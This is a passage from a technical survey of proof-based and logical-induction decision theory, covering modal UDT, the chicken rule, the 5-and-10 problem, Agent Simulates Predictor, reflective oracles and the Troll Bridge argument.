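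The commenter did not derive the claim, and Critch's theorem alone does not prove it. The theorem shows that certain proofs exist, such as a proof that two FairBots cooperate, but the guarantee for Slepnev's oracle agent depends on S having no proof of a wrong utility.

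## Decision problems that defeat each kind of agent

Slepnev's guarantee for the oracle agent requires S to prove a utility for every action. Some games between agents do not meet this condition. Other universes meet it, but their payoffs depend on what S proves about the agent, and the proved utilities are misleading. A bounded agent avoids some of these failures but fails in universes the oracle agent handles correctly.

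### Two oracle agents that check their actions in different orders

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* takes any action that S proves it does not take. The post does not specify the order in which the agent checks its actions. In 2013 Karl, who had earlier proposed the agent that proves lower bounds, showed that the order matters.

Karl's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents, A and A′, that both use PA. A first checks whether PA proves A()≠D (that A does not defect), and then whether PA proves A()≠C. A′ is the same program except that it checks the statement about C first. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player more than mutual defection, and both payoffs lie between 0 and 5. Each agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but when A plays A′, both give up.

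PA cannot prove that A and A′ choose alike, because it proves only what is true in all its models, and the two agents choose differently in some of them. A model of PA is a mathematical structure in which all of PA's axioms are true. The natural numbers are one model, but others contain extra elements. In some of these models, an extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0=1, so every sentence counts as provable. World 0 in the numbered series describes such models. Each agent's first check succeeds there, so A returns D and A′ returns C.

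The method of numbered worlds gives the rest of the game:

| World | A | A′ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | Each agent's first check succeeds |
| 1 | C | D | Each agent's second check succeeds |
| 2 | D | D | Defecting seems to yield 5, and cooperating 0 |
| 3 and above | gives up | gives up | Defecting has no single provable utility |

At world 2, both agents defect and get less than 5. From then on, PA can't prove that defecting yields 5, because this is false at world 2. It can't prove the payoff for mutual defection either, because at world 0 A defects and gets 5. Step 2 of the algorithm therefore fails for both agents.

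In a 2012 comment on Nisan's post, Slepnev said that exchanging C and D in the oracle agent should affect only the chicken stage. Karl's example shows that a difference there is enough to prevent cooperation. In other games too, the only utility that PA can prove for the first-checked action is the one it yields in a model where PA is inconsistent.

Slepnev replied that he had claimed cooperation only for identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified copy of itself if it can't prove that the copy won't exploit it. He saw UDT as essentially a theory for a single player who looks for logical copies of itself in the world, and thought games with several players need another idea. One candidate is the approach of Barasz and colleagues, in which agents cooperate without sharing source code, although Slepnev thought this had problems too.

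Another commenter suggested going back to lower bounds and replacing the time limit with a stronger oracle. The agent would look through every provable statement of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u" and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there was no highest one. Karl showed that this agent always returns an error:

- Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then PA proves A()≠a for every action a.
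- PA therefore proves every lower bound for every action, so there is no highest one and the agent returns an error.
- PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error.

The commenter then proposed that the agent go through the theorems of PA and return a as soon as it reaches one of the form A()≠a. Two such agents might still search in different orders, which Karl said is harmless only if PA can prove that both searches would first reach such a theorem for the same action. Otherwise, the agents again act differently in some model of PA.

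### Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem

Fallenstein found a universe with a single agent in which the chicken rule is what misleads the agent. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for its three outcomes, it works as follows:

- Action 2 yields 5.
- Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves A()≠1. In that case it yields 0.

PA is sound, so if A takes action 1, PA has no proof that it doesn't. Action 1 should therefore be worth 10, and a program that always returns 1 does get 10. Modal UDT takes action 2. For each outcome, starting with the best, it considers action 1 first.

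*Proof.* Let X be the sentence "if A()=1, then PA proves A()≠1".

1. Suppose PA proves X. From U's code, PA then also proves "A()=1 implies U()=0".
2. Suppose also that A()=1. PA proves "A()=2 implies U()=5" from U's code, so A's search stops there at the latest. A can have returned 1 only because PA proves that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5.
3. PA then proves two different utilities for action 1, so it proves A()≠1.
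4. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this argument from the code of A and U, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.
5. PA is sound, so X is true. If A took action 1, PA would prove A()≠1, which would be false. A therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

In the numbered worlds, A takes action 1 at world 0 and action 2 at every later world. Every sentence counts as provable at world 0, including A()≠1, so action 1 yields 0 there. PA therefore proves "A()=1 implies U()=0" and no other utility for action 1.

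An agent with an explicit chicken rule does no better. If it checks action 1 first, it takes that action only at world 0. If it checks action 2 first, it takes action 1 only at world 1. In both cases it takes action 1 because PA "proves" that it won't, and it gets 0. Benson-Tilsen's theorem that the chicken rule guarantees the best action covers only universes whose payoff depends on the action alone, so this result does not contradict it.

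According to Fallenstein, the agent fails because it judges an action by the wrong models. Modal UDT treats an action as leading to an outcome if it does so in every model of PA in which the agent takes that action. If the agent rejects an action, the real natural numbers are not among these models. As in the original 5-and-10 problem, the chicken rule, explicit or implicit, ensures that such a model exists, but the agent takes the action there only because, in that model, PA "proves" that it won't. This "proof" usually doesn't affect the payoff, but in Fallenstein's universe it reduces the payoff from 10 to 0.

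The agent also has no sign that anything is wrong. Fallenstein compares this universe with one that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. Modal UDT may choose badly there too, but PA proves no single outcome for action 1, which at least shows that PA is too weak for the problem. In the 5-and-10 variant, PA proves exactly one utility for each action, and the utility it proves for action 2 is higher.

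A can succeed in this universe by using a stronger formal system. Suppose A searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, while the universe still checks for proofs in PA. PA+1 excludes world 0, and at every later world A takes action 1 and gets 10. But the new agent fails in a similar universe that checks for proofs in PA+1.

A bounded agent can also succeed if the universe's search is bounded. Suppose action 1 yields 0 only if A()≠1 has a proof of at most k symbols. Let A be Slepnev's 2010 agent, which collects all proofs up to a limit N before choosing, with N exponentially larger than k. As shown earlier, if S is sound, it has no proof much shorter than N that this agent won't take a given action, so A()≠1 has no proof of at most k symbols. S can prove this within N symbols by checking every candidate proof. A therefore proves that action 1 yields 10,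 and takes it.

### When modal UDT is optimal

In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that modal UDT finds the best action in a large class of universes if its formal system is strong enough. The proof adapts a result for bounded proof searches that Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found earlier that year.

The theorem applies to provably extensional decision problems. A problem is provably extensional if the logic GL, and therefore PA, proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This definition makes the earlier idea of a fair problem precise. The original Newcomb universe qualifies, because the predictor only runs A and uses the result. Fallenstein's 5-and-10 variant does not appear to qualify, because the payoff for action 1 depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

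By the optimality theorem, for every provably extensional problem in the language of provability logic, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA with φ as an added axiom, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

*Proof.* Let φ state the true outcome of each action. Let b be an action with the best outcome. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+φ proves that if A takes b, it gets that outcome. PA+φ is sound, and modal UDT with a sound system does at least as well as the best outcome it can prove for any action, so A gets the best outcome.

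The axiom chosen in the proof contains the answer, which seems to make the result trivial. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a more useful version. Let T be any rival decision theory in the same language. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if modal UDT's formal system can prove which action T takes and what outcome T gets. Modal UDT can then prove that taking the same action leads to the same outcome, so it either takes that action or finds one at least as good.

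Fallenstein and Herreshoff simplified the choice of axioms further by replacing the special φ for each problem with PA+n, for a large enough n. The outcome of each action is given by formulas without propositional letters, whose truth values stop changing at some numbered world. PA+n excludes the worlds below n, so for a large enough n it proves each of these formulas or its negation. Counting the boxes in the universe's formulas gives a sufficient n. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem should hold for modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

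PA alone is too weak even for simple problems. In the earlier counterexample about proof length, where action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, modal UDT with PA takes action 2, which yields 5. With PA+1 it takes action 1. No single n is enough for every problem, because a universe can make the payoff of action 1 depend on the consistency of PA+n. An agent that uses PA+n then takes action 2, while one that uses PA+(n+1) takes action 1.

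### Universes built to punish one agent

For any given agent, one can write a universe in which that agent does badly and a trivial program does well. The argument comes from a LessWrong user called drnickbone, and Fallenstein put it into provability logic under the name "evil" decision problems. Let B be the agent to be punished, and let there be two actions:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() != B() else 0
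```

In this universe, B's action is the same whichever program is used as A. When A is B, the two calls return the same action and the payoff is 0, while a program that always returns the other action gets 10. This construction defeats any agent that returns an action, whether it uses an oracle, a bounded proof search or no proofs at all.

The universe is provably extensional, because it compares only A's action with a fixed value. The optimality theorem still holds, because it lets n depend on the problem. If B is modal UDT with PA+n, then n is too small for B's own evil problem. Modal UDT with a larger n can prove what B does and take the other action, but that larger agent also has its own evil problem.

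Fallenstein doubts that such a universe shows any error in B's reasoning. Another program would have done better in B's place, but B itself would still have got 0 if it had returned the other action, because both calls would have returned that action. In the 5-and-10 variant, by contrast, it seems that the same agent would have got 10 by taking action 1.

### Universes that pay for provable choices

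Patrick LaVictoire, one of the coauthors of Barasz, and Herreshoff found a simpler obstacle for agents with a provability oracle. It consists of two universes:

- Universe 1 yields 10 if PA proves A()=1, and otherwise 0.
- Universe 2 yields 10 if PA proves A()=2, and otherwise 0.

A program that always returns 1 gets 10 in universe 1, and one that always returns 2 gets 10 in universe 2. No decision theory in the language of provability logic gets 10 in both.

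*Proof.* A modal decision theory mentions the universe only inside boxes. At world 0 every box is true, so the theory takes the same action there whichever universe it is in. Suppose it takes action 1 there. Then A()=2 is false at world 0 in universe 2, so PA does not prove A()=2, and universe 2 yields 0. If the theory takes action 2 at world 0, universe 1 yields 0 by the same argument.

The optimality theorem does not apply because outcomes in these universes depend on what PA proves about the agent's action, not only on the action itself. The same is true of the earlier Newcomb universe, where the predictor relies on proofs in PA and modal UDT takes its default action.

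Slepnev's 2010 agent, A, gets 10 in both of LaVictoire's universes if it uses PA and its proof-search limit is large enough for a short proof. A always halts, so PA can trace its run. PA can also prove this, and it proves "if A()=1, then PA proves A()=1" from A's code. In universe 1, A therefore proves that action 1 yields 10, and takes it. In universe 2, it takes action 2 for the same reason. The oracle agent can't do this because PA cannot trace its run.

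### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is usually at least as powerful as the agent. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), a version in which the agent is more powerful. He had distilled it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, but the predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail and relies on general reasoning about it.

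For bounded agents, we can write the problem with two proof limits. The predictor searches proofs of at most n symbols and fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes that box alone:

```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if provable("A()=1", n) else 0
    return opaque if A() == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

Let A again be the 2010 agent, with a limit N exponentially larger than n. A proof in S of at most N symbols can then cover the predictor's entire search. If S is sound, A ends with 1,000.

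*Proof.* The 2010 agent always gets at least the highest utility that it has proved for any action. There are two cases:

- If the predictor fills the opaque box, A can prove this by tracing the search. It therefore proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,001,000", so it must get at least 1,001,000. Only taking both boxes yields that much.
- If the predictor leaves the box empty, A can prove that too. It therefore proves "A()=2 implies U()=1,000" and must get at least 1,000. Again, only taking both boxes does so.

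A takes both boxes in either case, so a sound S has no proof of A()=1. The predictor therefore finds none and leaves the opaque box empty, and A gets 1,000.

A program that always returns 1 gets 1,000,000, provided that the predictor's proof limit n is large enough for the short proof of what the program does. The same 2010 agent also gets 1,000,000 if its own limit N is reduced until n is exponentially larger than N. If A returns 1, the record of its run is then short enough for the predictor to find. S can prove this in a few lines, so A proves "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" and takes only the opaque box. The agent therefore gets 999,000 less with the larger limit.

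One reader commented on Drescher's original post that the predictor might as well be a rock, because its behavior doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that there is no dependence in UDT's sense. But the question at issue is whether that sense is the right one for making decisions, and UDT's definition can't settle that.

Readers also proposed small changes to the agent or the predictor. One reader suggested that an agent might prove that using any proof longer than n leads to only 1,000, and so rely on a shorter one. Slepnev replied that the agent could prove this, but his algorithm could not act on the conclusion by ignoring proofs it had already found. Another reader drew an analogy with FairBot and suggested a predictor that, like the program above, looks only for proofs that the agent will take one box. Slepnev thought the agent would still take both boxes unless it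 also limited itself to proofs of one kind. The argument above confirms this for the 2010 agent.

### Nesov's proposed repair

A few readers noticed that the agent's trouble starts when it uses all its computing power. Nesov suggested that the agent should decide early, and use the diagonal step to keep itself from proving what the predictor will do. His repair extends the finite chicken rule from proofs about the agent's own choice to proofs about the predictor:

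1. Search all proofs up to a limit M, which is too small to trace the predictor's run. If one proves that the predictor fills the opaque box, take both boxes.
2. Otherwise, look for proofs of what each action leads to, and act as soon as they are found.

The predictor fills the opaque box only after proving that the agent takes that box alone. So if the agent found a proof in step 1, it would take both boxes and the predictor would have proved something false. With sound systems, step 1 therefore finds nothing. The agent cannot prove within M that the box is full, but it may still be able to prove that the box is full *if* it takes that box alone, which is enough for it to choose that box. Because the agent decides after a short search, the predictor may have enough resources to prove what the agent will do.

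Slepnev objected that if the agent takes both boxes on learning that the predictor expects one, the predictor would surely expect two. Nesov answered that the agent is not supposed to learn this within M steps. Dai replied that an agent that goes through all proofs up to some length must eventually find one that simulates the predictor. Nesov responded that the agent stops long before it reaches proofs of that length.

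Dai's other objection is harder to answer. The agent in Nesov's repair must avoid predicting the predictor, so it has to know which part of the universe program U is the predictor, but nothing in U marks that part. Nesov conceded that he had no complete decision algorithm. He thought an agent might try to make as many facts as possible unprovable in advance but provable given its action, and suggested that this might be what it means to control a fact. One open problem he listed was to formalize the repair and prove that the predictor fills the box and the agent takes only that box.

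### Stronger axioms and stronger oracles

A predictor can make up for a small proof limit with stronger axioms. In Slepnev's 2011 formulation of ASP, the predictor's formal system proves things that the agent's cannot, such as the consistency of the agent's system. The predictor can then use a short proof to determine what the agent will do, even though it could not simulate the agent's search.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyses two versions of this kind. In both, one side searches for proofs in PA with no length limit, and the other searches for proofs up to length N in ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound.

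**The agent has ZFC.** ZFC has a short proof that A()=1 if and only if PA proves A()=1. A halts, so PA proves what it returns, and ZFC proves that PA proves only true statements. The agent can therefore prove that if it takes the opaque box alone, the predictor will prove this and fill the box. It cannot prove that it would get 1,001,000, so it takes only the opaque box and gets 1,000,000.

**The predictor has ZFC.** The predictor now has a bounded search, which PA can trace in full. Whether or not the opaque box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000 more, so the agent takes both. ZFC can prove in a few lines that the agent does this, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1,000.

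A commenter on the post argued that taking both boxes may be right when the predictor has ZFC, because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so from the agent's point of view the predictor might make mistakes. The commenter still found it troubling that PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=0" but not "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000". If PA proved both or neither, the agent would at least have a sign that something was wrong with its view of action 1.

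The problem also remains when neither side has a limit. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the bounded search with a halting oracle and the unlimited search with an oracle one level higher. The higher oracle determines what follows from PA+Π₁, which is PA with an extra axiom for every true sentence of the form "every number n has property P", where a finite calculation can check P for each n. "This program never halts" is one such sentence, since it means that for every n, the program is still running after n steps. PA+Π₁ therefore contains every correct "no" from an ordinary halting oracle, and can trace the run of a program that uses one.

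Adding only consistency axioms would be a simpler way to strengthen PA, but *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* finds that even a hundred of them are not always enough for a predictor. It too suggests adding all true sentences up to some level of complexity.

With the two levels of oracle, the results are the same as before:

| Agent | Predictor | Boxes taken | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | Opaque box alone | 1,000,000 |
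| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Both | 1,000 |
| ZFC, halting oracle | PA+Π₁, higher oracle | Opaque box alone | 1,000,000 |
| PA+Π₁, higher oracle | ZFC, halting oracle | Both | 1,000 |

The agent loses whenever it can derive the prediction without assuming anything about its own action. It wins when it can't derive the prediction this way but can prove that the prediction will be right.

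### Whether the problem is fair

If the Agent Simulates Predictor problem (ASP) is unfair, an agent that fails in it may have nothing to correct. Ordinary Newcomb problems count as fair because only the agent's choice matters. ASP is not extensional in this sense, because the payoff also depends on how the agent computes its choice. Suppose two programs both return 1, one immediately and the other after a computation too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor fills the box for the first and leaves it empty for the second, so the same action yields 1,000,000 in one case and 0 in the other.

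Several people disagree in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* about whether agent simulates predictor (ASP) is fair. One of them had defined three formal classes of fair problems for UDT, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The three classes are essentially equivalent, and none of them includes ASP. But they also exclude ordinary programs without oracles, so the same person left open whether a better definition might include ASP.

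Another defense of ASP is that it captures something about real bargaining. Suppose a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best response to 9, so the worse predictor gets nine times as much. An agent may face such situations whether or not they are fair.

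A third view is that ASP becomes fair when it is repeated many times and the predictor can learn from earlier rounds. The agent's behavior over the whole series then determines the predictions, whatever its code looks like.

### Failures due to the oracle, the limit or neither

The limited predictor problem, which Slepnev worked out with much help from Dai, separates two difficulties that ASP combines. The predictor runs the agent for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will take both boxes.

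The oracle agent solves this problem if N is large enough. Each call to the oracle takes one step, so the agent finishes quickly, and S can prove that it does. If the predictor can also run the oracle calls, S proves that the prediction will match the choice, and the agent takes only the opaque box.

An ordinary proof searcher fails if N is a large random number, meaning one with no description much shorter than its own digits. The universe's code contains N, so it has more than about log N bits. Any proof about the universe must include that code, so it is at least as long. Trying all the strings of that length takes more than N steps, so the predictor stops before the agent finds its first useful proof. Even when N has a short description, Slepnev's version of the 10^L agent, modified to track its own running time, needs N to be at least doubly exponential in the length of the natural proof.

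This failure comes from using a bounded search, and an oracle removes it. The same is true of failures in universes where the natural proof is longer than the agent's limit.

The oracle causes the failure in LaVictoire's two universes, where PA cannot prove what an agent with an oracle will do. The failures in Karl's game and Fallenstein's 5-and-10 variant also depend on questions about proofs of unlimited length, because in some models of PA the answer to every such question is "yes". A bounded agent doesn't have to consider such models, because S can rule out proofs of a contradiction up to any fixed length. It can solve a bounded version of Fallenstein's universe. In Karl's game, two agents with finite chicken rules would still need to prove that neither rule applies, and that proof may exceed their length limits.

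Evil problems defeat every agent that returns an action, whether it uses a halting oracle or a proof limit. Both kinds of agent can also fail on Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). The agent takes both boxes when its proof limit is larger than the predictor's, when it has an oracle and the predictor has a proof limit, and when both have oracles.

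## Other kinds of oracle, and probabilities instead of proofs

### An oracle for programs that revise their output

Karl's lower-bound agent has no chicken rule, but it needs a time limit. In 2013 Wei Dai suggested removing the limit with a stronger oracle. This oracle takes programs that may change their output any number of times while they run. If a program's output eventually stops changing, the oracle returns the final output in one step.

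Such an oracle can solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P halts, we can write a second program that outputs "no", runs P, and changes its output to "yes" if P halts. The output changes at most once, so the oracle returns the right answer.

The stronger oracle also lets an agent compare infinitely many theorems at once. Dai's agent uses a program that lists the theorems of PA of the form "A()=a implies U()≥u" and outputs the action with the highest u so far. If there is a highest bound, the output eventually stops changing and the agent takes that action; otherwise, the agent returns an error. With only a halting oracle, the agent could confirm that a given bound was the highest, but if there were no highest bound, it would keep finding higher ones forever. Dai also liked that the design would work with infinitely many possible actions.

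Karl used Löb's theorem to show that no bound is the highest, so Dai's agent always returns an error. Karl's own agent avoids this because it stops with a finite list, which always has a highest entry, and modal UDT avoids it because its list of outcomes is finite. Dai accepted the objection and saw no way to fix his agent without adding something equivalent to the chicken rule. An ordinary program couldn't usefully approximate his agent either, because it would keep finding higher bounds forever.

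### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle cannot in general predict programs that consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to the same oracle. These programs may flip coins, so each has some probability of returning 1. The oracle takes a program M, which must halt with probability 1, and a fraction p:

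- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The third case avoids the paradox of a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always return 0, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered 0, M would always return 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is correct. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs.

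An agent can't rely on this oracle to identify sentences that lack proofs. Suppose a program searches for a proof of P in S and returns 1 if it finds one. If S proves P, the oracle must answer 1 when p is 1/2, but if S does not prove P, the search never halts and the definition allows any answer.

The agent in *Reflective Oracles* chooses by asking an oracle about a probability instead of searching for proofs. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program W that returns the utility of each, scaled to between 0 and 1. A second program E returns 1 with probability (W(1) − W(0) + 1)/2. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes the oracle's answer, 0 or 1, as its action. In the choice between 5 and 10, let action 1 be taking 10. Then W(1) is 1 and W(0) is 0.5, so E returns 1 with probability 0.75, and the agent takes 10. The agent needs no chicken rule because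 it evaluates both actions by running W, whichever one it ends up taking.

But W has to specify what each action leads to. Fallenstein and colleagues let W replace the agent's own action and leave everything else in the universe unchanged, as causal decision theory prescribes. They prove that when such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent therefore defects against its own copy.

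Jessica Taylor tried to build a version of UDT that would avoid this. To evaluate an action, Taylor's agent considers an altered oracle that always answers the agent's own question with that action and leaves all other answers unchanged. The agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself and takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. But if the predictor asks the oracle what the agent returns, instead of repeating the agent's question, the altered oracle gives the same prediction for both actions, so the agent takes both boxes. The agent also fails to cooperate with an equivalent program written differently, much like the agents that replace only the visible copies of themselves in U.

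The altered oracle would have to change its other answers to match. This may be impossible to do consistently, because if a program always returns 1, no reflective oracle can answer that it returns 0. Taylor thought this resembled the problem that the chicken rule solves, but didn't know how to apply the rule here. By March 2015 the researchers described this version of UDT as unsatisfactory. One commenter suggested that an agent could instead use a reflective oracle to reason about itself under uncertainty, but didn't know whether this would offer anything that a halting oracle doesn't.

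A 2016 proof established that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to the probability of each of the oracle's answers, but it never shows how close they are. The estimates may keep changing by ever smaller amounts, unlike the guesses about the oracle agent's choice, which become exactly right after finitely many revisions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, a kind of self-prediction that the chicken rule is designed to prevent.

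A program can compute the oracle's answers for some restricted sets of questions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of questions about programs, where each program asks a limited number of questions, all from the same set. They turn this set into a finite game whose Nash equilibria supply the oracle's answers, so any method for finding equilibria also finds the answers. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes another computable version, which is accurate only about programs that run for a short enough time.

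### Probabilities before proofs

An agent could also use probabilities instead of definite answers. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a logical inductor, an ordinary program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day. The paper compares each sentence to a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the sentence's probability that day.

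Meanwhile, a separate process keeps proving theorems. Roughly, the prices belong to a logical inductor if no trader, meaning a strategy computable in polynomial time, can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If one in ten sentences of some kind turned out to be true and the market kept pricing them at 50 cents, a trader could profit by selling them. The prices therefore have to reflect such patterns, often long before a proof is available. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives a computable algorithm that meets this criterion. The algorithm assigns probabilities to statements about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities.

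An agent can use these probabilities to compare the expected utility given each action. The probability of U()=u given A()=a is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of A()=a. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this divides by zero. If the action's probability is small but not zero, any error in the probability that both are true is magnified, and *Musings on Exploration* explains that the resulting error grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the action. For example, if A()=10 has probability 0.001 and the probability of "A()=10 and U()=10" is too low by 0.0005, then the probability of U()=10 given A()=10 is too low by 0.5.

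Estimates for rejected actions can therefore be as misleading as spurious proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example for the choice between 5 and 10. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and buys conditional contracts, which become void if their condition is false. The trader uses them to set the expected utility of taking 5 at its true value and that of taking 10 near 0. The agent takes 5, which voids the contracts about taking 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

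This example may not work for the standard logical inductor. According to *passing troll bridge*, once a proof appears that taking 10 yields 10, another trader can bet on it without risk, and can bet enough to overwhelm the first trader. In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles*, Sam Eisenstat agreed that suitably modified logical inductors could solve the 5-and-10 problem with proofs. The example was meant to stand for harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove the action-utility statements and must generalize from experience.

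### Exploration instead of the chicken rule

The direct counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework for assigning probabilities to sentences, this may leave the action with only an infinitesimal probability, smaller than every positive fraction. In *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent instead takes an action if its probability falls below a small threshold ε, and otherwise compares expected utilities. In the choice between 5 and 10, contracts about taking 10 are now sometimes settled, so the rich trader eventually loses its money. In the long run, the agent takes 5 at most a fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes 10.

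The chicken rule never triggers if S is sound, but an exploring agent does sometimes take bad actions. It can explore ever more rarely, but *density zero exploration* explains that the total amount of exploration must still be infinite. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day n, the expected number of explorations is only 1, and a rich enough trader can survive the losses. With probability 1/n, the expected number is infinite. However, *a difficulty with density zero exploration* finds that even this doesn't guarantee infinitely many explorations when the agent learns only after a long delay whether it explored.

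Endless exploration is also dangerous if some actions are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of launching a nuclear arsenal, and argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth the utility it gives up.

An agent that explores also loses some of what UDT was meant to gain. In another example from *Two Major Obstacles*, the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability its logical inductor assigned to it taking 5. An agent that almost always takes 5 gets about 105, and one that almost always takes 10 gets about 10. But the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent explores. Taking 10 therefore seems better by 5 on any given day, and the agent ends up almost always taking 10. Slepnev had made the same objection to giving each copy of an agent its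 own source of randomness.

A second obstacle is making the agent updateless. Suppose the agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a powerful predictor considers both equally likely. The agent can take 5 or 10 and keeps what it takes. When the bit is 1, it also receives 100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, for an average of 57.5. The exploring agent almost always takes 10 and gets only about 10. To do better, it would have to choose a policy using the probabilities it had before learning the bit, as in counterfactual mugging, but a logical inductor has no fixed set of earlier beliefs that can serve this purpose.

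### The Troll Bridge argument

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads to a bad choice, and credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream, which yields 0. Crossing safely yields 10, but if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge blows it up, which yields −10.

In the version for proof-based agents, the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. This is essentially the earlier universe in which preferring the shortest proof fails. PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent takes the stream. Limiting the proof search does not help. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, if the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols, the proof that the action fails is only about log n symbols long. Any proof that it succeeds is too long for the agent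 to find.

One can defend the proof-based agent's refusal to cross, because it cannot prove that PA is consistent. An agent with probabilities should be able to take a small risk. Suppose it gives probability 0 to everything S refutes, and follows these rules:

1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If not crossing has probability 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, choose the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross in a tie.

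The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. S can reason as follows:

- Suppose S proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
- The agent's probabilities agree with the proof, so it did not cross because crossing had the higher expected utility.
- It must have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10.
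- So if S proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, S proves it.

The agent is then certain that the bridge would blow up, so it takes the stream. The argument still works if the explosion means a loss of only 0.000001. The agent would risk almost nothing by trying the bridge, but it believes there is no chance of success.

*Troll Bridge* extends the argument to exploring agents by connecting their rules to the chicken rule:

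| What makes the agent take an action it might otherwise reject | Kind of agent |
|---|---|
| S proves that it will not take the action | Proof-based |
| The action has probability 0 | Probabilities that agree with all proofs |
| The action has probability below ε | Logical inductor with a threshold |
| A random draw with probability ε | Explores at random |

The troll then blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. According to the post, an agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löb argument and stop crossing. The post does not prove this claim.

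### Doubts about the argument

Some readers thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sound, because it would cross only after proving that crossing is a good idea, and PA, if consistent, has no such proof. The post's author replied that this does not excuse the probabilistic agent, which can cross without such a proof.

*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because a troll can punish exploration in almost any learning algorithm, and no agent can learn what its actions cause if the environment punishes experiments. But an ordinary learning agent can cross if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, because each safe crossing confirms that expectation. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* counts a problem as a genuine Troll Bridge only if the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs are.

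The argument may also not apply to every logical inductor. *passing troll bridge* finds that an agent probably fails if its probabilities jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears. An agent using a standard logical inductor also seems to fail, because traders can bet without limit on a proved sentence. The post also describes a modified version that limits how many shares each trader can trade per day. In this version, a rich trader can keep the price of a successful crossing high even if a proof of the explosion appears. The agent would still cross despite the proof, so the step from "S proves that crossing fails" to "crossing fails" no longer works.

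This modified agent seems to cross the bridge, but the result assumes that an unproved conjecture about gambling is true and that proofs of successful crossings aren't systematically delayed. The modified program isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit its slow response to proofs. According to the post, though, all the theorems in *Logical Induction* still hold for it.

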